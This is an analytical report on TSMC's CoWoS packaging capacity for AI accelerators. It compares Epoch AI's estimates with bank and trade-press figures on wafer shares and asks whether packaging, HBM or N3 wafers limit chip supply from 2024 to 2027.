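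| Google | 51,000 | 81,000 (13%) | 70,000 (Broadcom) | 96,000 (Broadcom) | 13% (Broadcom) |
| AMD | 49,000 | 55,000 (8.6%) | 45,000 | 52,000 | 8% |
| Amazon | – | about 47,000 (7%) | – | – | 3% (AWS and Alchip) |

Amazon's figure is the four designers' combined 87% minus the other three designers' shares. Rounding alone could move it by about 3,000 wafers in either direction. Dividing 1,205,000 Trainium2 packages by 47,000 wafers gives about 26 working packages per wafer, which is plausible for an interposer somewhat smaller than 3.3 reticles.

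For Nvidia and AMD, JPMorgan's wafer counts are within about 10% of Epoch AI's. The gap is wider for Google because JPMorgan counts everything Broadcom orders, which can include Meta's custom chips as well as TPUs. It may also include Broadcom's network chips, since *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) named the Jericho3-AI as a CoWoS product. Epoch AI's 81,000 wafers for Google are 84% of JPMorgan's 96,000, not far from the 78% of Broadcom's 2026 wafers that Morgan Stanley assigns to TPUs. The two wafer counts may well be compatible, although JPMorgan's method isn't public and some of the gap could be disagreement.

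SemiVision's 13% is Broadcom's share, so Google's part of it should be smaller, although Epoch AI treats the figure as an exact match for Google. SemiVision's 3% for AWS and Alchip probably understates Amazon's share. Marvell, which SemiVision gave 8%, also worked on Trainium, so some of its wafers were probably Amazon's.

Morgan Stanley's 2025 figure for Nvidia is 425,000 wafers, 48,000 more than Epoch AI's. Part of the difference is that the bank also counts Nvidia's network switches. Epoch AI's model may also be missing some Blackwells. Matching Huang's total would take another 460,000 Blackwells, or about 30,000 wafers at 16 per wafer and 95% yield. That would raise Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia to around 407,000 wafers, or 63% of capacity. But the model counts about 300,000 more Hoppers than Huang gave, so the net correction would be smaller.

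### How independent the estimates are

The chip counts come mostly from company accounts, so they provide a check on what suppliers tell the banks. The capacity figure is less independent. Epoch AI takes year-end capacities from SemiWiki and TrendForce and draws a straight line between them, and its main source is the same SemiVision post that gave Nvidia 63%. Estimates that divide by similar totals are more likely to produce similar percentages, so comparing wafer counts is a better test.

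The chip counts also depend partly on the trade reports. Epoch AI counts TPUs by dividing Google's spending by an estimated price per chip. That price depends partly on the cost of packaging, which Epoch AI estimates using reports of how TSMC allocates capacity. Packaging is only one part of a TPU's cost, so the effect is probably small. The B200 cost estimate relies on the reports more directly, because it assumes that Nvidia's share is 63% to 70%, a range Epoch AI took from press reports and did not estimate itself.

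Nvidia's percentage is quite sensitive to the capacity figure. Here is the same 377,000 wafers over different totals for 2025:

| Total capacity (wafers) | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| 600,000 | 63% |
| 644,000 (implied by Epoch AI's 58.5%) | 58.5% |
| 700,000 | 54% |
| 887,000 (including other companies' lines) | 43% |

The first three figures are reasonable for TSMC alone. A line drawn through the low ends of the press ranges gives 600,000 wafers, and one through the high ends gives 690,000. The last figure comes from DIGITIMES, which forecast 1.313 million wafers worldwide in 2026, an increase of 48%.

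Epoch AI counts each chip no matter who packaged it but divides by TSMC's capacity alone, so any accelerators packaged elsewhere make the four designers' shares of that capacity look too high. DIGITIMES expected ASE and Amkor to have capacity for 17,000 wafers a month between them by the end of 2025, compared with more than 65,000 at TSMC.

The 2024 share is harder to reproduce. If Nvidia's 187,000 wafers were 53.4% of capacity, the total was 350,000. A straight line between the midpoints of the press figures gives only about 312,000, which would make Nvidia's share 60%. Epoch AI may have assumed higher capacity that year. The reported rise of five percentage points between 2024 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia's share grew, though the doubling of its wafers is much better supported.

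Epoch AI runs the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges, and reports 90% intervals. Those intervals reflect the ranges it chose, so they would not reveal an error shared by all the press reports on capacity.

### Why there are two totals for the top four

One Epoch AI page says that the four designers used "over 90%" of CoWoS capacity in 2025, while Epoch's longer methodology gives about 87%. The figures differ mainly because they account for the eight-week lag in different ways. The longer methodology dates the chips eight weeks before their sale and divides by capacity in calendar 2025. The other page counts chips in the year they were sold and moves the capacity window back to roughly November 2024 to November 2025. TSMC's capacity in that window was about 580,000 to 625,000 wafers, less than in calendar 2025.

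The longer methodology puts the four designers' total at about 560,000 wafers. Dividing that by the smaller capacity gives 90% to 97%, so the choice of window is enough to explain the gap. The pages also treat inventory differently. The "over 90%" page assumes that only half of the half-finished chips had reached packaging and adds no unsold chips for Google or Amazon, and both choices lower its result. The 87% figure is better for comparison with other calendar-year estimates.

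That leaves 13%, or about 84,000 wafers, which Epoch AI labels "Other". Some of it went to designers not tracked in the model, such as Meta and Microsoft, and some to products that aren't accelerators, such as programmable chips and network switches, including Nvidia's. The rest could be unused capacity, stock held by partners such as Broadcom, or chips missing from the model. If Nvidia did ship 460,000 more Blackwells than the model includes, over a third of "Other" would be Nvidia's.

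### Wafers, chips and computing power

A customer with half the wafers does not necessarily get half the chips, because fewer large packages fit on a wafer. The move to Blackwell reduced the number of packages Nvidia got from each wafer, as TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Capacity Reportedly Falls Short of GPU Demand* (2024) predicted. Nvidia's wafer count doubled between 2024 and 2025, but its GPU output must have grown more slowly.

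Chip counts are misleading in the other direction, because a larger package usually holds a more powerful chip. By Epoch AI's conversion rate, 1.5 Trainium2s equal one H100, so the 1.2 million Trainium2s that Amazon had packaged in 2025 were equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. Wafer share doesn't account for performance either, so comparing computing power across companies requires multiplying each chip's count by its performance.

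Nvidia's share of spending on TSMC's CoWoS packaging in 2025 was probably higher than its share of the wafers. Epoch AI prices a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000 and a CoWoS-S wafer at $12,000. Nvidia was using CoWoS-L for Blackwell, while the model assumes the other three designers used CoWoS-S.

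## Does packaging limit the supply of AI chips?

An accelerator needs processor dies, HBM and packaging, so output depends on whichever of the three runs out first:

accelerators made ≤ the smallest of the numbers that processor wafers, HBM and packaging each allow

More packaging capacity raises AI chip output only if there are unpackaged processor dies and enough HBM to go with them. Suppose that in one quarter there are enough processor wafers for 1 million chips, enough packaging for 1.1 million and enough HBM for 1.3 million. Chipmakers can finish 1 million, and another packaging line wouldn't increase that. Full CoWoS lines don't prove that packaging is the limit, because TSMC can build just enough packaging for the processor wafers it expects to make, and then both will be full.

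By that test, packaging was probably the main limit until early 2025. HBM then became scarcer. In 2026 the evidence points more to N3 wafers, although TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that packaging was still holding customers back.

### The shortage up to early 2025

Trade reports in 2024 described CoWoS supply as too small for the GPUs on order. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Wei repeatedly said that CoWoS was "sold out through 2025 and into 2026", while leading-edge processor wafers were easier to get.

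Epoch AI's own estimates fit that account. They give the share of world supply that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used in each quarter:

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS capacity | Share of HBM, by value |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | about 85% |
| Q2 2025 | 83% | – |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The same four companies used only about 7% of advanced processor wafers (3 nm and 5 nm) in 2024 and 10% in 2025. TSMC could have doubled that in early 2025 by taking about a tenth of the supply from makers of phones, PCs and other products, though this would have been painful. It could not have doubled their CoWoS use, because they already had nearly all of the capacity.

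The four designers used 64% of HBM in late 2024, but the rest was not all spare, because Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect at the end of December. Samsung alone may have shipped them 7 million stacks that month. Epoch AI values those at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, half to two-thirds of the HBM that the four designers didn't use. It assumes that most were HBM2E, an older type that Nvidia's newest GPUs did not use, so the stockpiling probably did little to limit Nvidia's supply.

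The 99% estimate for early 2025 is uncertain. Supply and demand are so close in that quarter that in many of the model's runs, the four designers use more CoWoS capacity than existed. The estimate also depends on when Nvidia made the 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that it later wrote off. Epoch AI's assumptions imply that about half were packaged in the first quarter of 2025. At 29 packages per wafer and 95% yield, that half would have taken about 12,000 wafers, or nearly a tenth of TSMC's capacity for the quarter. If Nvidia made more of them earlier, TSMC had some spare packaging capacity in early 2025.

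### HBM becomes scarcer

The CoWoS shortage eased in the spring of 2025 because TSMC was adding lines quickly. Demand for HBM was growing even faster, since each new GPU carried more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, about three and a half times as much as an H100. By the second half of the year, SK Hynix and the American memory maker Micron had sold all the HBM they could make in 2025.

The 97% for the last quarter is probably a little high. Epoch AI assigns all of Nvidia's half-finished chips to that quarter, using a balance sheet dated late January 2026, so some of the HBM in them belongs to 2026. But the same assumption inflates the CoWoS figure, so the gap between the two figures is more reliable than either one.

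It is harder to say how much CoWoS capacity was idle. The 16% that the four designers did not use in the last quarter comes to about 32,000 wafers, enough for some 480,000 GPUs the size of a B200, but some of those wafers went to other products. Stocks of CoWoS-S packages built up in mid-2025, while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, remained in short supply. Nvidia could therefore have been short of packaging while TSMC had spare capacity on other lines.

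TSMC's management, however, said in October 2025 that capacity for AI chips was very tight in both wafer production and packaging, according to a summary of the call by the software company VectorShift. That doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI, because a packaging line can be fully booked while customers that can't get enough HBM may not use all the capacity they booked.

### The case that N3 is now the limit

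The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in March 2026 that the main shortage had moved to processor wafers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) described CoWoS as "tight but easing" and TSMC's N3 capacity as one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest.

They argue that too many chips need TSMC's N3 process at the same time. Most accelerators sold in 2025 had 5 nm-class dies, but in 2026 all the main families will be on N3. Nvidia is moving with Rubin, Google with its TPU v7 and v8, and Amazon with Trainium3, while AMD had already moved with the MI350X. Nvidia's Vera processor and the newest network switches from Nvidia and Broadcom also need N3. Phones and PCs had been the main users of N3, and TSMC had not expanded its capacity fast enough to supply the new chips as well. TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

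Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run N3 at more than 100% of its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, and UBS estimated about 108%. A plant can exceed its nominal capacity by getting more out of its tools or sending some manufacturing steps to other fabs, but these gains are limited. A larger increase requires new cleanrooms, and SemiAnalysis did not expect TSMC to catch up with demand within two years.

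TSMC also has fewer wafers than before that it could switch from other products to AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that accelerators, server processors and network chips for AI will use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10%, which covers only accelerators and includes 5 nm wafers in the total. At 86%, switching every remaining N3 wafer to AI would increase AI's supply of those wafers by only about a sixth.

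Phone makers are the most likely source of extra wafers in the meantime, because rising memory prices are making phones more expensive and cutting sales. SemiAnalysis estimated that phones would use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If a quarter of those went to AI instead, TSMC could make dies for about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. If each Rubin needs a 5.5-reticle interposer and about ten of those fit on a wafer, packaging 700,000 Rubins would take another 70,000 CoWoS wafers, or about 6% of what TSMC's lines could process in 2026. So even if N3 is the tighter limit, packaging might be nearly as tight.

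HBM could run short before packaging does. For the same amount of memory, HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM, and SemiAnalysis expects the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. Ordinary DRAM has also become so expensive that its profit margins match or exceed those on HBM, which gives memory makers less reason to switch production to HBM.

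SemiAnalysis also says CoWoS lines might be full without being the main constraint, because TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the N3 wafers it expects to have. Any extra packaging capacity would sit idle. Morgan Stanley used the same reasoning in November 2025, when it raised its CoWoS forecast because TSMC was adding N3 capacity.

### What TSMC has said in 2026

Wei seemed to disagree in July. When an analyst asked about EMIB-T, a competing process from Intel, Wei replied that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TrendForce's *TSMC Welcomes Intel's EMIB for More Market Flexibility* (2026) reported the remark in nearly the same words. The more widely repeated phrase "extremely tight" comes from Wang's DIGITIMES article *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains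 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026) and does not appear in TSMC's English transcript.

Wei added that he welcomed Intel's process because it would help TSMC sell more processor wafers. That would require TSMC to have more wafers to supply, which seems unlikely when its N3 lines are already more than full. He may have meant wafers made on older processes. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026, and Blackwell's dies do not use N3. Wei may also have been thinking about later years, or being diplomatic about a competitor.

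On the same call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts were assuming that demand for 3 nm and smaller processes exceeded TSMC's supply by 30% to 50%, and asked whether the real gap was much larger. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". TSMC was therefore reporting severe shortages of both wafers and packaging, but did not say which was worse.

Wei also gave a reason to distrust any estimate of unmet demand. He said he believed each customer's forecast, but that when he added them up, "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore sends people to check whether data centres are ready for the chips. It also moves investment between wafer production and packaging as bottlenecks appear, and sometimes test equipment has been the bottleneck.

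TSMC's construction plans are stronger evidence about N3, because a new fab is an expensive commitment. The company normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target. In July it was already making an exception with three more N3 fabs, and in October it announced a fourth, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of that quarter's call. The schedule is:

| New N3 fab | Start of volume production |
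|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan | 2028 |

New fabs take time to reach full output, so the first two will probably add more N3 supply in 2028 than in 2027. TSMC is also converting 5 nm tools to N3. Wei confirmed that the company was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk plans to build. In its prepared remarks, TSMC gave no comparable schedule for packaging, although some of the 13 plants it is building in Taiwan are for packaging.

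### Shortfalls and prices

Press reports in June put the CoWoS shortfall near 20% and forecast that it would narrow to 10% by the end of the year. At a capacity of 130,000 wafers a month, a 10% gap would be 13,000 to 14,000 wafers, depending on whether the percentage is of supply or demand. Both percentages are well below the 30% to 50% that Sanders gave for advanced wafers. That fits SemiAnalysis's ranking, but the comparison is rough because neither source explained how it measured demand, and customers who know they can't get N3 dies may book less packaging.

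In late October, Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC was considering a 20% increase in CoWoS prices. This would suggest that CoWoS capacity is tight, since a supplier with spare capacity would have trouble imposing such an increase, but it could also reflect TSMC's rising costs. Wei said in July that the company was paying more for its tools. The increase would also be small for customers. At Epoch AI's price of $17,000 for a CoWoS-L wafer, with 16 packages per wafer and 95% yield, it would add about $220 to the cost of a B200, which sells for at least $33,000. TSMC could probably raise the price that much even if N3 were the tighter limit, so the report is weak evidence about which input is scarcest.

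Two of Morgan Stanley's recent revisions suggest that whether packaging limits chip supply depends on the customer. In December, the bank cut its forecast for Amazon's Trainium3 partly because of limited N3 supply, which more packaging would not fix. AMD was short of packaging in September, when delays at outside packagers left its GPUs with less space on TSMC's lines.

### Ways round TSMC's lines

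Customers short of CoWoS capacity can send some of the packaging work to ASE, SPIL or Amkor. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia used Amkor to package H200s for China after news that the US would allow their export. Nvidia had no spare capacity on TSMC's newest lines, and the H200 is an older design with a single processor die, which makes it easier to move to another supplier.

Moving server processors to outside packagers also frees space on TSMC's lines for accelerators. That space can be lost if a packager falls behind, as happened with AMD's Venice processor.

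Intel's EMIB replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate beneath the edges where two chips meet, so the package uses no CoWoS wafer. EMIB-T adds vertical connections through the bridges to help deliver power to HBM. SemiAnalysis says that Amazon and Google are adopting EMIB to different degrees for Trainium and the TPU. In October, Wei said he thought no other company was yet mass-producing packages as large as TSMC's five-reticle ones. If he is right, the largest accelerators may be the hardest to move away from CoWoS.

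TSMC will probably still package most accelerators. DIGITIMES Research forecasts that it will package 85.8% of the high-end cloud accelerators shipped in 2027, which would leave about 3.7 million chips for other companies to package.

None of these routes produces more N3 dies or HBM. If N3 supply is the limit, packaging a TPU at Intel frees CoWoS capacity at TSMC that may go unused. Customers' interest in EMIB therefore suggests that at least some of them expect packaging to limit their chip supply, though they may also want a second supplier or a lower price.

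### The reported gap for 2027

Some reports put the 2027 shortfall at about 700,000 CoWoS wafers, more than a quarter of expected demand. UBS's figures imply almost no shortfall. If capacity across all packagers rises in a straight line between the bank's year-end estimates, the total for 2027 is:

12 × (160,000 + 250,000) ÷ 2 = 2,460,000 wafers

UBS puts demand at 2.475 million, only 15,000 more. A much larger gap appears if the supply figure covers TSMC alone while demand still includes wafers that other companies will process:

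| Supply counted | Monthly capacity, end of 2026 to end of 2027 | Total for 2027 | Gap to UBS's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| All packagers | 160,000 to 250,000 | 2,460,000 | 15,000 |
| TSMC, higher forecast | 130,000 to 200,000 | 1,980,000 | 495,000 |
| TSMC, lower forecast | 130,000 to 170,000 | 1,800,000 | 675,000 |

The last row is close to 700,000. Subtracting TSMC's higher total from Morgan Stanley's mid-2026 demand figure of 2.682 million leaves 702,000, which is also close. A mismatch of this kind may explain the reported gap, but other combinations of forecasts could produce a similar number.

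The gap could also be larger than the first row shows. If industry capacity stayed at 160,000 wafers a month until the end of June and only then began rising to 250,000, the total for the year would be 2.19 million wafers, 285,000 short of demand. The demand figure may leave out chips that customers would buy if they could get them.
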